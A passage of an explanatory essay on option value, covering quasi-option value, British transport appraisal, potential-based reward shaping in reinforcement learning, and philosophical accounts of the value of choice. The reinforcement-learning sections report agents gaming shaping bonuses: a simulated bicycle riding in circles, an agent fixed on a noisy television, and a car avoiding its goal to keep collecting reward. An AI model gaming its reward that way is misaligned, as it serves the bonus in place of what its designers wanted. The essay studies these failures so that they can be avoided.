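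With a present yield of 2, the planner who can wait and learn can get 5 and the now-or-never planner can get 4, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is the difference, 1. With a present yield of 4, both planners develop at once and get 6, so the difference is 0. Quasi-option value is 3 in both cases.

Traeger also gives a name to the value of being able to carry out a project later without having learned anything. He calls it the simple option value, and in the example it is 2. The full value of waiting, compared with never developing, is therefore

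simple option value + quasi-option value = 2 + 3 = 5

The planner should develop now only if the project's net present value, meaning its worth compared with never developing, is above this total. The net present value is 4 in the first case, so she should wait, and 6 in the second, so she should develop. If she compared the 4 with only the quasi-option value, which is 3, she would develop by mistake.

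The right amount to add therefore depends on what the appraiser has left out. If he valued preserving the land on the assumption that nobody will ever develop it, he has to add 5. If he allowed for later development but not for learning, he has to add 3, and if he allowed for both, nothing. The firm in Pindyck's investment model also has nothing to add, because its threshold of twice the project's cost already allows for the value of waiting.

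Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's value the simpler guide to a decision, because the planner should wait whenever it is positive. He thinks quasi-option value and simple option value together give more insight into the reasons for the decision, because they measure the gain from learning and the value of a delayed project separately. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, however, concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work.

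### Option value in British transport appraisal

When the British government appraises the opening or closure of a railway station, it has to decide how to treat option value. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal*, in an edition apparently from 2021, defines option value as what people would pay to keep a service available for trips they don't yet expect to make, "over and above the expected value of any such future use". This is the premium from the debate Weisbrod started, and it depends on people's attitude to uncertainty. The OECD uses the term in a similar sense.

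The department gives the example of a car owner who values a local train in case he can't drive one day. A full estimate of the benefits to users already includes the average value of such trips. The premium is an extra amount he might pay as a kind of insurance. A positive premium is plausible here because someone stranded in a village is in much the same position as Ann. People who would use a train mainly for outings may be more like Beth.

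The department tells appraisers to leave option value out of the central estimate of a project's net present value, even when they have put a money figure on it. They should then recalculate with it included to see whether the ranking of the projects changes. In most cases, the department considers it enough to score option value by the number of households affected. More than 1,000 households is a large impact, 250 to 999 is moderate, and fewer than 250 is slight. The department limits money values to local railway stations and good local bus services because there is little evidence about the amounts involved.

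Several of the department's rules prevent double counting. A household near two stations loses its option value only if both close. Any option value people get from owning a car has already influenced their decision to own one. The department also has a category for non-use value, which is what people would pay to keep a service they will never use. Appraisers should count only altruistic reasons, such as concern for elderly neighbours, because other entries already cover benefits such as lighter traffic.

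The Department for Transport revised the unit in May 2022, and its *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025) still lists option and non-use values as a separate entry. On the department's definition, this entry doesn't count anything twice, because the estimate of user benefits contains the expected value of future trips and the separate entry contains only the premium. An appraiser could still count value twice by asking residents in a survey for the most they would pay to keep their station open. People who might use the station would include the trips they expected to make, so adding their answers to the user benefits would count those trips twice.

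## Bonuses that are charged back when an option is used

An appraisal based on averages needs quasi-option value because it leaves out what the planner will learn. A chess program also leaves something out, because it can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. The score counts the pieces on each side and often includes a mobility term, which rewards a side for the number of legal moves it has. Having many legal moves doesn't in itself win the game, but a side with many moves tends to do better after the point where the search stopped, so the mobility term stands in for value that the search missed.

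The program also avoids counting value twice when it uses the mobility bonus. If the search reaches checkmate, the program uses the result of the game and ignores mobility. It scores only the last position in each line of play, so keeping its pieces mobile doesn't add the bonus again on every move. Designers of learning programs can get much the same effect by subtracting the bonus for a position when the agent leaves it.

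### Why repaid bonuses leave the best policy unchanged

Let Φ(s) (phi) be a score for situation s. A potential-based bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that giving an agent this bonus in every period does not change which policy is best, for any scores, even meaningless ones.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a whole run that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

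[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so the two cancel. If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the last remaining term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state in which nothing more happens.

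Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless, but any added bonus that isn't potential-based makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Suppose two routes lead to the same place, and the bonus favours one of them by an amount Δ that no set of scores could produce. Someone can then build an environment in which the other route gives Δ/2 more true reward, and an agent with the bonus will take the worse route. Such a bonus may be harmless in other environments, but a designer who uses one has no general guarantee that it will be.

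### The same option with the bonus repaid

Consider again the option that pays V when the agent exercises it. Earlier, the agent earned λV in every period it kept the option and never had to repay it. Now let λV be the score for holding the option, and let the score be zero once the agent has exercised it. In each period of holding, the agent receives γλV − λV, a small loss of (1 − γ)λV. When it exercises, it pays λV. If it holds for n periods and then exercises, its bonuses add up to

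−(1 − γ)λV(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) − γⁿλV = −λV

The total is the same for every n. The table compares the two bonuses at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02.

| Plan | Real payoff | Score if the agent keeps the bonuses | Score if it repays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise now | 1.00V | 1.00V | 0.98V |
| Exercise after 10 periods | 0.90V | 1.10V | 0.88V |
| Exercise after 100 periods | 0.37V | 1.63V | 0.35V |
| Never exercise | 0 | 2.00V | −0.02V |

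The last column is the real payoff minus 0.02V in every row, so the agent exercises the option at once, as it should. It also has no reason to hoard options, because acquiring one gives it a bonus of γλV and whatever it does afterwards subtracts the same amount in present value.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The simulated bicycle mentioned earlier, which circled instead of reaching its goal, comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. On each lap it received reward for the stretch towards the goal and no penalty for the stretch away from it.

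Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal with a reward of 100. Each step between the four positions, in either direction, subtracts 1, and there is no discounting. The direct trip is therefore worth 100 − 3 = 97, or 106 with a bonus of 3 for every step forward. But with the bonus, an agent that takes one step forward and one step back gains 2 and then loses 1, so every detour adds 1 to its total. The agent can repeat the detour as often as it likes, so it can collect more from detours than from the goal.

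To fix this, Klassen gives the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a detour lowers the agent's total by 2, just as it did without any bonus. Every route to the goal earns the same total bonus of 9.

### Who needs a bonus that changes nothing

If the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, an agent that can already find the best policy gains nothing from it. It helps agents that can't look far enough ahead or haven't yet learned what their actions lead to.

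If an agent plans only k periods ahead, the bonuses add up to γᵏΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀), because the scores in between cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan, so the agent in effect adds up its real payoffs for k periods and then scores the position it has reached, as a chess program does with mobility.

In the example with acts A, B and C, suppose that the first state has probability 0.75, so that waiting is worth 8.5 and A is worth 8. An agent that looks only one step ahead counts 8 for A and nothing for waiting, so it takes A and loses 0.5. If the waiting position is given a score of 8.5, the agent chooses correctly. A score of 1, the option value, would be too low because the agent is missing the whole continuation value, of which option value is only a small part.

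Scores that equal the true continuation values are ideal, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. Designers don't know these values, but they can often make a rough guess. Klassen describes tests in which an agent had to cross a grid, losing 1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The score was an estimate of how many steps remained. In similar tests on a ten-by-ten grid, Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reports much faster learning with a score of this kind, even when the score was halved.

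The speed-up has been studied less on harder problems. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies have used grids and other simple systems, and robotics engineers have mostly relied on ordinary bonuses. There is also a theoretical reason not to expect too much. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a potential-based bonus is equivalent to giving the learner well-chosen initial estimates. The learner gradually replaces these estimates as it gains experience.

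A badly estimated score for holding an option can stop an agent that plans only a short way ahead from ever exercising it. Suppose the score is 2V, twice the value of exercising, and γ = 0.99. An agent that plans ten periods ahead compares V for exercising now with 0.99¹⁰ × 2V = 1.81V for still holding the option at the end of its plan. It holds, makes the same comparison in the next period, and never exercises. An agent that plans at least 69 periods ahead exercises at once, because the discounted score is then below V. The theorem is about agents that maximise their total over the whole future. The agents that most need the bonus don't do that, so their score has to be reasonably accurate as well as charged back.

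### Treating learning as a decision problem

Agents can also go wrong by ignoring what they might learn. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study this in *BAMDP Shaping* using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a decision problem in which the agent's situation includes everything it has observed as well as its physical position. An action can then improve the agent's situation by giving it information, even if the agent doesn't move. The best policy for a BAMDP explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

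The main example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat 21 units of food per period. Crossing to a nearby bush uses up 5 units. The bush has a one in ten chance of supplying 150 units per period, and otherwise it supplies nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

- If the caterpillar stays on the weed forever, it gets 21/0.05 = 420.
- If it moves to the bush and stays there whatever it finds, it can expect 280.
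- If it tries the bush and goes back to the weed when the bush is bare, it can expect 600.

The trip is worthwhile only because the caterpillar can turn back. Many common learning algorithms ignore the option to turn back because, like the naive planner in Wei's study, they act as though they would never revise their beliefs. A caterpillar that planned this way would stay on the weed for life and lose 180. A bonus for trying new plants could correct the error.

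The same bonus can lead a caterpillar to the wrong choice if it has already counted the option of turning back in the trip's value. If the bush had food only one time in fifty, the trip would be worth about 400 on average, about 20 less than staying at home. A bonus of 25 for making the trip would make the caterpillar go anyway.

Lidayan and her co-authors split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much the agent's observations have changed that worth. The value of opportunity already allows for everything the agent may learn later, so this split differs from one between a fixed plan and an option value. The value of information can be negative. For example, a caterpillar on an untried bush can expect 637, but once it finds the bush bare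 it can expect only 394.

### What common bonuses stand for

Lidayan and her co-authors use this split to explain why the usual bonuses help in some environments and fail in others. Each bonus is a rough signal of one or both parts of the value, and it misleads the agent when it does not track that value.

| What the agent earns a bonus for | Part of the value it signals | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
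| Observations it failed to predict | Information | Random events that teach it nothing |
| Situations it has rarely visited | Information | An endless supply of useless novelties |
| Varied actions | Information | A large bonus makes behaviour too random to get anywhere |
| Getting closer to a goal | Opportunity | Progress by a measure that doesn't decide success |
| Avoiding surprises | Opportunity | Safe places that happen to be unpredictable |

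For example, a penalty for surprises may suit a driverless taxi, since erratic traffic is dangerous. If the penalty also covers the changing advertisements in Times Square, the taxi will make pointless detours to avoid them. In a safe environment, an agent with the same penalty may just stare at a wall.

The best-known failure is the noisy television. An agent that earns a bonus for unpredicted observations finds a screen that shows random images. It can never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never runs out and the agent stays in front of the screen. This can also happen by accident. Forbes and colleagues mention a developer whose *Pokémon*-playing agent had a version of the problem because the bushes in the game are visually noisy.

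Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the failure in a row of eight positions, with the only reward at the far end and a "television" near the start. Watching it moved the agent at random between two positions, so even a well-trained predictor was wrong half the time. When the weight on the bonus was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost none of the real reward.

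They then replaced the bonus with two that the agent can't collect indefinitely. One gives each position a fixed score for unfamiliarity, which the agent loses when it leaves. The other rewards the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, and random images can't keep raising that accuracy. With both in place, the agent found the real reward sooner than with no bonus and kept going back for it.

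### Bonuses for what the agent has learned

An ordinary potential-based bonus uses a score, Φ, that depends only on the present situation, but a bonus for learning has to depend on the agent's whole history. Lidayan and her co-authors prove that the 1999 theorem still holds when Φ depends on history. If the bonus is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h is the history before a step and h′ is the history after it, the best way of learning with the bonus is also the best without it. No other form of added bonus guarantees this. The result applies to meta-learning, in which an outer program searches for a good learning procedure.

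The test was a gambling problem with two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The learner has ten pulls and doesn't know which lever is which. Learners explored too much at the start of training, so the score was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever lever paid out first. With the repaid bonus, the outer program found good learners sooner and still reached the best strategy.

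When the agent received the same count as an ordinary reward, the outer program selected learners that stuck with the first lever that gave a reward, even if it was the bad one. Sticking with the bad lever can greatly reduce the total reward, since nine more pulls of it yield 0.9 on average, compared with 8.1 for the good one.

Most reinforcement learning involves a single agent learning one task, usually in repeated attempts called episodes. A bonus that depends on the history of training is harder to control here, because its size keeps changing between episodes. For this case, Lidayan and her co-authors prove a weaker result, which requires that the score have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a score can't keep rising by noticeable amounts forever, so eventually no policy can gain much by raising it. After enough training, the policy that looks best with the bonus is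 therefore as close to the true best as desired. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and the proof assumes either that all episodes are the same length or that the agent receives any outstanding bonuses when an episode ends early.

The number of different things the agent has tried is a score that meets both conditions. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, a bonus based on this score made the agent try more levers before settling on the rewarding one. A bonus for varied behaviour over the last ten pulls made the agent switch between the rewarding lever and useless ones indefinitely.

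Their largest test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill. It can't drive straight up, so it must first climb the opposite slope to build momentum. It loses 1 in every period until it reaches the flag. They compared three bonuses:

- The car earned reward in each period for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting.
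- The car earned the same bonus but repaid it whenever it rolled back. This left the best policy unchanged but didn't help it learn, possibly because every useful swing up the slope led to a penalty on the way down.
- The car earned a bonus based on the greatest distance it had ever reached. It learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus.

The second result shows that charging bonuses back can cancel their encouragement along with their harm, unless the score reflects something the agent keeps. The car loses height when it rolls down but keeps what it has learned about climbing. These are small, standard problems, and the Mountain Car comparison used ten training runs for each bonus, so the results illustrate the theory better than they predict how a large system would behave.

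### Whether to cancel the bonus when an episode ends

The cancellation in the original proof is complete only if the process never stops, or always stops in the same final state. If an episode ends after N steps, a term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and the agent can affect it by choosing where to finish. If the agent still holds its option at the end and the score of 0.02V is never deducted, it would turn down a last-minute payoff of 0.01V to keep the option. In 2017 Grześ proposed setting the final score to zero, which deducts any bonus the agent still has.

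Forbes and colleagues extend this to almost any bonus. Their method adds the bonus to the agent's reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. For example, if the bonus is 1 on each of nine steps and γ = 0.99, the method subtracts about 9.47 on the tenth and last step. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as each bonus depends only on what the agent has already done in the episode.

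They regard the delay as an advantage. The agent takes a long time to discover that the bonuses are worth nothing overall, and they guide its exploration in the meantime. However, the agent may at first learn from a large penalty at the end that the later parts of a task are bad, when those are often the parts it most needs to explore. To avoid this, they also offer a version that subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final penalty averages zero.

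Lidayan and colleagues object that cancelling at the end of an episode is wrong for bonuses that reward information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. This seems right, but it doesn't count against cancelling in general. An option that disappears when the episode ends has no further value, so the agent should give back the score it received for that option. Lidayan and colleagues do this in their own gambling test, where they set the final score to zero because the learner has no pulls left.

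The choice also affects how strong the guarantee is. With the recipe from Forbes et al., the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged from the first episode onwards. Under the other approach, the agent keeps its credit for learning, but only bonuses that meet the two conditions become safe, and this happens only eventually.

### Empowerment as an added reward

Empowerment is the bonus closest to a direct reward for having options. It measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, usually as the mutual information between the two, which is how much someone could learn about the agent's action by seeing the result. If the agent can bring about eight different results, each with certainty, and is equally likely to choose any of them, its empowerment is 3 bits, because identifying one of eight results takes three yes-or-no questions. If its actions make no difference, its empowerment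 is zero.

Forbes and colleagues attribute such bonuses to a general expectation that agents do better, on average over many possible tasks, if they keep their options open. Lidayan and colleagues split empowerment into two signals. One rewards varied actions, which helps the agent gather information. The other penalises situations in which its actions no longer have predictable effects, such as being caught by a predator. This explains a result that Mohamed and Rezende reported in 2015. When lava was flowing towards their agent, it barricaded itself in, even if that left it only a tiny corner. Researchers had usually expected empowerment to draw agents to the middle of a room or to a junction, where they have the most influence.

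In an invented example, an agent adds empowerment to its ordinary rewards, and the bonus is never charged back when it uses an option. The agent is in a hall with seven doors and can also stay where it is, so it has eight possible results and 3 bits of empowerment. Each door leads to a different room and locks behind the agent, which reduces its empowerment to zero. The agent knows that one room contains a reward of 10. If it receives λ per bit for each period it stays in the hall, staying forever is worth 3λ/(1 − γ), or 300λ at γ = 0.99. It therefore never opens a door if λ is above 1/30. The bonus would be the same if all seven rooms were empty, because empowerment measures how many results the agent can bring about, not how good they are.

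If the agent instead has to repay 3λ when it leaves the hall, it goes straight to the room with the payoff at any weight. This works because the hall has a fixed score, but many programs calculate empowerment from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that always stayed in the hall would then have zero empowerment there, because seeing the result would reveal nothing about its action. The score would depend on what the agent does later, which violates a condition of the proof by Forbes and colleagues. They accept that their method can't guarantee the best policy for most empowerment bonuses. A designer can avoid this problem by calculating empowerment as though the agent chose each action with equal probability, whatever it really does. Each situation then has a fixed score, and the 1999 theorem applies.

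## The view that having choices is good in itself

If a utility function adds a bonus for holding an option and later subtracts it, the total counts only what the option leads to. That suits a designer who cares only about results. But some people also value having had a choice, and for them the subtraction removes something that should count. Several philosophers and economists think this preference is reasonable. If they are right, a utility function for such a person is incomplete without a term for choice.

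### Fasting and starving

Economists usually value a set of alternatives by the best thing in it. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) considers a shopper who can afford many baskets of goods until every basket except her favourite becomes unavailable. She buys the same basket as before, so in standard theory she is just as well off. Sen argues that choosing may itself be a valuable part of a person's life, in which case she has lost something.

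His best-known example compares two people who eat nothing. One is fasting, and the other is starving because he has no food. Fasting means going without food that one could have eaten, so a person can prefer fasting to eating normally without wanting to starve. If her food disappears, she will eat nothing, as she planned, but she can no longer fast.

Sen writes x/S for the outcome of choosing x from the set S. If the set shrinks to T, the person may still end up with x, but the outcome is now x/T, and she can give it a different utility. Suppose she gives 5 to eating normally, 8 to fasting with food in the house, and 0 to starving. Losing the food then lowers her utility from 8 to 0, although she was never going to eat it. The ordinary expected utility calculation can handle this, because the outcome's utility already includes the value of having the choice. Adding 3 to the 8 because food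 was available would count that value twice.

If an outcome includes the set of options the agent chose from, almost any pattern of choices fits some utility function. Economists commonly assume that a person who picks x from a large set will also pick it from any subset that contains x. Sen imagines that he would choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but might refuse to read it if the government banned all the others. This breaks the rule if the outcome is just "reads *The Times*". If the outcome also includes the set he chose from, his choices don't break the rule, but only because, as Sen accepts, the rule now "demands nothing at all". An agent that values choice can therefore be coherent, but its coherence is no evidence that it has this value.

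### Freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter argues more generally, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), that freedom has a value that doesn't depend on the value of the particular things one is free to do. He calls this its non-specific value. Freedom to travel is valuable partly because travel is, but in his view it also has non-specific value. Money is similar, in that people want it without having decided what to buy.

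Carter's claim doesn't by itself justify a separate term. Money is useful to someone with no purchase in mind because she expects to find a use for it later. Freedom can be useful in the same way, and Carter counts this as one kind of non-specific value, but a full expected utility calculation already includes this value. A separate term is justified only if having choices would still be valuable to someone who knew exactly what she was going to choose.

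Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes a case in which having options seems valuable in itself. A man believes he has several options, thinks them over and picks the one he considers best. By luck, it was the only one he had. He gets what he would have chosen anyway, and it felt like a choice at the time. Wall expects him to judge, once he learns the truth, that his choice lacked something significant. In Wall's view, autonomy, or leading one's life on one's own terms, depends partly on what one could have done if one had decided differently.

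The example is useful because it differs from an ordinary choice only in the man's real alternatives. But it relies on the reader sharing his reaction. Wall assumes that autonomy makes a life go better, and presents his conclusions as conditional on that assumption.

Wall suggests that even a worthless alternative can add to a person's autonomy if she deliberately passes it over for something good. But he rejects the principle that more alternatives are always better. Some are tempting enough to draw people away from the lives they want to lead. People also need to be able to make binding commitments, such as marriage, which reduce their later choices.

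### When an extra alternative makes things worse

In his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better Than Less?*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the usual argument for having more choices. As Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises it, the argument is that nobody has to take an additional option, so someone who doesn't want it is no worse off and someone who does is better off.

One of his cases is prenatal testing. Where parents can test for conditions such as Down's syndrome and legally end a pregnancy, having a child with such a condition has become more of a choice. The new option doesn't change what a couple does if they would have the child anyway, but other people may now hold them responsible for having the child. They can't avoid this by refusing the test, because refusing is also a choice.

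Sen's notation can describe this case too. For these parents, having the child after choosing to may be a worse outcome than having the child when nobody could have chosen otherwise. Including choice in the description of an outcome lets choice have a value, which can be negative. A term that always adds utility for an extra alternative would misrepresent what this couple wants.

### Ranking menus by counting

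To put the value of choice into a utility function, a designer needs a way to compare menus, the sets of alternatives from which the agent will choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible-looking axioms leave only one way to rank menus by the freedom they offer:

- Any two menus with a single alternative offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two alternatives offers more freedom than either alternative alone.
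- If the same new alternative is added to two menus, the comparison between them stays the same.

In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees explains the first axiom by saying that a person with only one option has no real choice. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons are transitive, so if menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, and B at least as much as menu C, then A offers at least as much as C.

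To prove this, suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only take a blue car. By the first axiom, they have the same freedom. If each can also take a bicycle, then by the third axiom "train or bicycle" offers the same freedom as "blue car or bicycle". So replacing one alternative with another doesn't change how much freedom a menu offers, whatever else is on it. Since we can turn any menu into any other of the same size by replacing alternatives one at a time, all menus of the same size offer the same freedom.

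By the second axiom, "train or blue car" offers more freedom than "train". By the third, adding a bicycle to both menus keeps the larger one ahead, so a menu of three offers more freedom than a menu of two. Adding more alternatives in the same way shows that a menu of four ranks above a menu of three, and so on. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of alternatives.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, treats this ranking as an attempt to capture an intrinsic aspect of freedom, and the ranking does ignore how useful the alternatives are. One strange result of the theorem is that a traveller who can choose between a train and a red car has no more freedom than one who can choose between a blue car and a red car. The third axiom causes this by requiring the red car to add as much freedom to the menu that already has a car as to the one that doesn't.

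Critics, including Sen, objected that poor or nearly identical alternatives add little freedom. Three dreadful jobs, for example, don't seem to offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call their result "the naive principle of simply counting". The theorem is probably most useful as a warning that axioms can sound reasonable and still lead to an implausible measure of freedom.

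An agent that maximised this measure could also easily exploit it. If every alternative on its menu added to its utility, it could paint its car a different colour each day and count each colour as a new alternative. It would collect whichever alternatives were easiest to get, whether or not it had any use for them.

### Arrow's case for flexibility

Kenneth Arrow proposed a different account in 1995, in which freedom is valuable because people don't know what they will want later. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy describe a whole body of work that gives this as the main reason for caring about freedom of choice. (The economist David Kreps had already modelled such a preference for flexibility in 1979.) In models of this kind, the value of a menu S is

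Σ P(θ) × max u(x, θ), with the maximum taken over the alternatives x in S and the sum over θ

Here θ (theta) stands for the preferences that the person might turn out to have.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want a train or a car next month. Whichever she wants will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4. A menu with only one of them has an expected value of 7, and a menu with both has a value of 10. Adding a second car that differs only in colour, which she will never care about, doesn't change the menu's value, and neither does adding a two-day walk she would never choose. Arrow's approach therefore avoids the odd results of counting options, without assigning extra value to freedom.

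The gain of 3 from having both options is ordinary option value. If Arrow is right that freedom has no value beyond this, a separate term for freedom always counts the same value twice, as long as the calculation allows for changes in the person's preferences.

Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still supported this interpretation, though only "mildly". The fasting example counts against it. If a woman knows that she won't eat the food in her house, and u depends only on what she eats, the formula gives the food no value, but she would say that she couldn't fast without it. Arrow's supporters could reply that few people are so certain of what they will do, and that she really wants the food in case she changes her mind. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* points out that a preference for larger menus can come from either motive, so observing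 that preference doesn't settle the matter.

### An alternative that nobody will use

One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether an agent would give up anything to keep an option it knows it will never use.

In the running example, if B yields 6 instead of nothing in the second state, an agent that has waited always takes B and never uses C, so C's option value is zero. Neither an ordinary agent nor one with an option-value term would give up anything to keep C. But an agent that values having a choice between two acts at 1 would give up as much as 1 to keep it.

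An option-value term can even make the agent want fewer alternatives, which would be strange for an agent that wanted more choice. The original B yields 10 in the first state and nothing in the second. If we add a new act, D, which yields 9 in the first state and 3 in the second, the agent will never use it, because B is better in the first state and C is better in the second. The best policy is therefore still worth 7. But taking D in both states is worth 6, while the best fixed plan used to be worth 5, so option value falls from 2 to 1. With a weight of 1 on option value, the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to have D removed.

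The thought experiment must rule out any chance that the agent will use the alternative, because if there is even a small chance, paying a little to keep it may simply be prudent. The alternative also mustn't have any effect just by being available. For example, an employee may want to keep a second job offer, even though she will never accept it, because it helps her negotiate her pay.

Wall's example suggests a further step: imagining that the unused alternative is removed in secret. If a person thinks this would make her life worse, she values having the choice, but if she doesn't mind as long as she never finds out, she values the feeling of having it. A utility function can include either of these two values.

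If an agent values having a choice in itself, the amount to add to its utility function is what the choice is worth to it apart from any better outcome the choice leads to. In the original example, raising the probability of the first state from 0.4 to 0.75 lowers the option value from 2.4 to 1. The agent still chooses between B and C, so the value of having that choice shouldn't change just because B has become more likely to be useful.

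This makes it harder to repair the counting measure. A designer will want to give less weight to poor or duplicate alternatives. An obvious method, weighting each one by how likely the agent is to want it, brings back Arrow's expected gain, which is already in the total. The designer could instead ask whether an alternative was worth considering when the agent turned it down. A good meal passes this test for someone who is fasting, even though she was certain not to eat it. The test is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to use the alternative.

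### Delay that the agent wants

An agent that values choice for its own sake may behave just like one that counts option value twice. The earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 2% per period never used its option. This was a mistake because the person who wrote its utility function cared only about the payoff.

Now suppose that using the option would bring 100 units of utility, and that the agent values having the choice open in itself, at 2 units per period. It still never uses the option, but holding it forever brings 200 units of something it wants. It would also buy options it never meant to use if the price were low enough, and it would be right to do so by its own standards. *Maximizing freedom of decision* similarly argues that people are sometimes naturally more interested in their future freedom of decision than in current expected utility.

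Sen's description of outcomes leads to less delay, because the value comes from choosing one thing when others were available. An agent that gets 2 units for having chosen freely doesn't get them until it chooses. Waiting one period reduces both those 2 units and the 100 it gets from the chosen outcome by 1%, so the agent has no reason to wait.

The agent may still wait to collect more alternatives. Suppose it starts with one alternative and gains another each period, and each alternative on the menu adds 2 to the outcome when it chooses. Waiting is worthwhile until the agent has 49 alternatives, which takes 48 periods. By then the payoff of 100 is worth only 62 in present terms. The agent does choose in the end, but it has given up 38 for a larger menu.

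Wall's account of autonomy also gives people a reason to choose, because making commitments is an important way for them to lead their lives on their own terms. Someone who turned down every career and every marriage to keep the others available would miss part of what makes choice valuable. But Wall also wants people to have enough options after a commitment to keep making their own decisions, so some of the value lies in having choices open.

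### Whether a limit would help

Extra choice might stop being valuable at some point. Wall notes that even if autonomy is good for people, more of it may not benefit them beyond a certain level. According to *Do we have too much choice*, several political philosophers go further and hold, or seem to assume, that extra choice stops being important at around the level that well-off citizens of rich liberal countries already have. That is much more controversial than the claim that there is a limit somewhere.

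Satiation of this kind helps with the agent that collects alternatives. If alternatives beyond the tenth add nothing, it chooses after nine periods, when the payoff is still worth 91. Satiation doesn't help with the agent that gets 2 units per period for having a choice open, because that agent still does better by never choosing, even though it stops looking for more alternatives once its menu is large enough.

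The designer could lower the value that agent gets for each period from 2 to 0.9. Leaving the choice open forever would then be worth 90, so the agent would use an option worth 100 but would still never use one worth 80.

Limiting the total value the agent can get from having choices is more reliable. If that value is always between 0 and 20 in present terms, the agent won't give up more than 20 units of everything else to get it. In the example with 2 units per period, the agent would wait ten periods and then use the option, for a payoff worth about 90.

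A limit on how much utility the agent assigns to having choices is accurate if the person whose values the function is meant to express stops wanting more choice at some point. If she doesn't, the limit makes the agent commit sooner than she would like. A designer who isn't sure may still prefer to include a limit, because without one, overestimating how much the person cares about choice could lead the agent to sacrifice everything else she wants.

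## How to tell a double count from a real preference for choice

A designer who doesn't know how much a person cares about having choices can watch what that person pays for. If she pays more for a larger menu, she must expect to gain something from it. She may be unsure what she will want, she may like having alternatives, or she may have counted their usefulness twice. The designer often can't tell which explanation is right from the person's choices between menus alone. It helps to know what she later picks from the menus, and what each alternative is worth to her once she has learned which state she is in.

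### What a ranking of menus leaves open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when a person's ranking of menus looks like uncertainty about her future tastes. She has to be able to compare any two menus drawn from a finite set of alternatives, and her comparisons must be transitive. Her ranking must also satisfy two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
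- If adding some alternatives to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one doesn't improve that menu either.

An example shows the reason for the second axiom. A diner thinks that salad adds nothing to a menu with steak. If her only reason for wanting choice is that she is unsure of her tastes, she must expect to like steak at least as much as salad whatever mood she is in. That remains true when the menu also has fish, so salad adds nothing to that menu either.

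Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when we can find a list of states, each standing for a possible future taste, and a utility u for each alternative in each state, such that the person ranks menus by

value of menu A = Σ max u(x, s), with the maximum taken over the alternatives x in A and the sum over the states s

This is Arrow's formula without the probabilities. u can absorb them because making a state twice as likely has the same effect as doubling all the utilities in it.

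Take an agent for which every added alternative improves the menu. It satisfies the first axiom, and it can't break the second, which applies only when an addition leaves a menu no better. Kreps's theorem therefore applies to this agent, even if it knows what it will choose. Suppose it gets 3 from x and 1 from y, plus a bonus of 1 for each alternative on its menu. The table compares its scores with those of an imaginary person who gets no bonus but has two possible tastes.

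| Menu | Best payoff | Bonus for alternatives | Agent's score | Taste 1 (x 4, y 1) | Taste 2 (x 0, y 1) | Imaginary person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
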